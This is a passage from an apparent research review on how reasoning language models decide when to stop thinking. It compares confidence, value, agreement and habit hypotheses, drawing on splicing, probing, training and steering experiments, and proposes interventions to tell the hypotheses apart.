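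Some models have a setting for reasoning effort, but comparing its levels can't distinguish the value hypothesis from the habit hypothesis, because both predict longer traces at higher effort. The setting might change how much thought is worth. However, *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret words such as "some" and "or", points out that gpt-oss's effort levels also change the prompt. A model might write more at high effort because it has learned to associate that wording with long traces.

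*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* contrasts people, who tend to abandon hard items, with reasoning models, which keep working on them. A person who fails quickly may have judged that more work would bring little. For a model, further text might keep its value if training favoured features of long responses for their own sake. To test the value hypothesis, researchers therefore have to specify in advance what the model is supposed to value. Otherwise they could explain a long trace by assuming that the model valued length.

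### Stated answers and learned habits

The agreement hypothesis has the most direct experimental support. In the answer-splicing experiment, Qwen3-1.7B was usually ready to stop after a statement of the answer it had settled on, but rarely after a wrong number and never after a random sentence. The random-sentence result also counts against a pure confidence threshold, because the answer had already settled in those traces, yet the model was not ready to stop without a statement of it.

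*The Termination Circuit*, the LessWrong post that reports the experiment, concludes that a model should stop sooner if it states a candidate answer sooner. This would be easy to test with a prompt. Lorup's traces suggest the effect would be limited in larger models, since Qwen3.5-9B often reasoned at length after first stating its final answer.

Agreement could also explain some long traces on unanswerable questions, because the model has no computed number for a statement to match. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that overthinking often begins when a model's first intuitive answer conflicts with its later reasoning. This fits the agreement hypothesis, but the other two standards also predict longer traces after such a conflict, because it lowers confidence and makes further checking more valuable.

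Most evidence for learned habits comes from training experiments. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to formulas with undefined variables. On GSM8K, it then wrote much longer responses to both complete and incomplete problems and declined the incomplete ones less often. The model probably didn't learn much mathematics from 50 examples, so the training probably changed its style of response. It may also have learned a way of checking answers that has its own condition for stopping.

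Training a model to refuse unanswerable questions may also shorten its responses to answerable ones. Gu and colleagues rewarded a Qwen3 model for correct answers and for refusing questions with missing information, but not for brevity. After training, its average response to hard, answerable mathematics problems fell from 44,000 tokens to 34,800, and it solved about as many problems within eight attempts as before. A token limit during training may have contributed to the drop, as it did in other reinforcement learning experiments.

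A habit of writing a certain amount can't explain the splicing results, because changing one number in a sentence changed whether the model was ready to stop. A habit of ending the trace after a matching answer statement could explain them. The model would then have acquired its check through habit, and the check would respond to whether the answers agree.

### A useful predictor is not necessarily the model's criterion

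Many results on stopping identify a regularity that an observer can use, but don't show that the model's own stop depends on it. For example, LearnStop predicts fairly well when an exit is safe, and probes can read signs of correctness from hidden states. The search behind Huang and colleagues' claim that models "implicitly know" when to stop has the same limitation.

Economists have long had a similar debate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Milton Friedman defended models in which people behave *as if* they maximised utility, whatever process produces their choices. Simon wanted to know the process, including how people search and when they stop. An as-if account of a reasoning model may be enough for someone who only wants to save tokens, but it becomes risky when the model or the questions change, because the pattern it describes may no longer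 hold.

Even a perfect reading of a model's expectations would leave its standard unknown. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) makes this separation explicit in an external stopping rule. The rule first learns to predict the outcomes of stopping, and only then learns when to stop for a given token price $\lambda$. The value of stopping at point $i$ is

$$u_i = y_i - \lambda C_i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $C_i$ is the number of tokens. Take the earlier case in which 1,000 more tokens would raise confidence from 0.90 to 0.92. At a price of 0.03 per 1,000 tokens the rule should stop, and at 0.01 it should continue, although its expectations are identical.

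To find out what the model itself responds to, researchers have to change one proposed cause while keeping the others as steady as possible. Each hypothesis calls for a different intervention:

| Hypothesis | Intervention | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | Raise or lower the confidence signal in the hidden states, with the text and trial answer unchanged | The end-of-thinking token becomes likely once the signal passes a certain level |
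| Value of further thought | Vary the stated token price and the reward for a correct answer at random | The stop moves with both, mainly on questions where more thinking helps |
| Agreement | Change the internally computed answer, then insert a statement of either the old or the new one | The model stops after the new answer and continues after the old one |
| Learned habits | Train copies of a model on the same solutions with different lengths and endings | The stop moves on new questions while confidence and trial answers stay the same |

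The test of value needs a separate measure of how much the model would gain from further thinking. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* proposes giving the same model the same question with randomly chosen token budgets and measuring how its success rate changes. Researchers could then compare the point where extra tokens stop helping with the point where the model stops by itself.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) carried out the kind of intervention that the confidence test requires, but on a different decision, whether to call a software tool. A linear probe could predict this decision, sometimes before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the hidden states along the corresponding direction reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. After a reversal, the reasoning often justified the new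 decision.

That is stronger evidence than the probe alone, but the push also made the reasoning longer, so it affected more than the choice of tool. A similar experiment on stopping would need to rule out such side effects. If a push raises the end-of-thinking token's probability, researchers should check that the trial answer stays the same and that a random push of equal size does not also raise that probability. Otherwise, the push might end the trace by changing the answer or disrupting the reasoning rather than through confidence.
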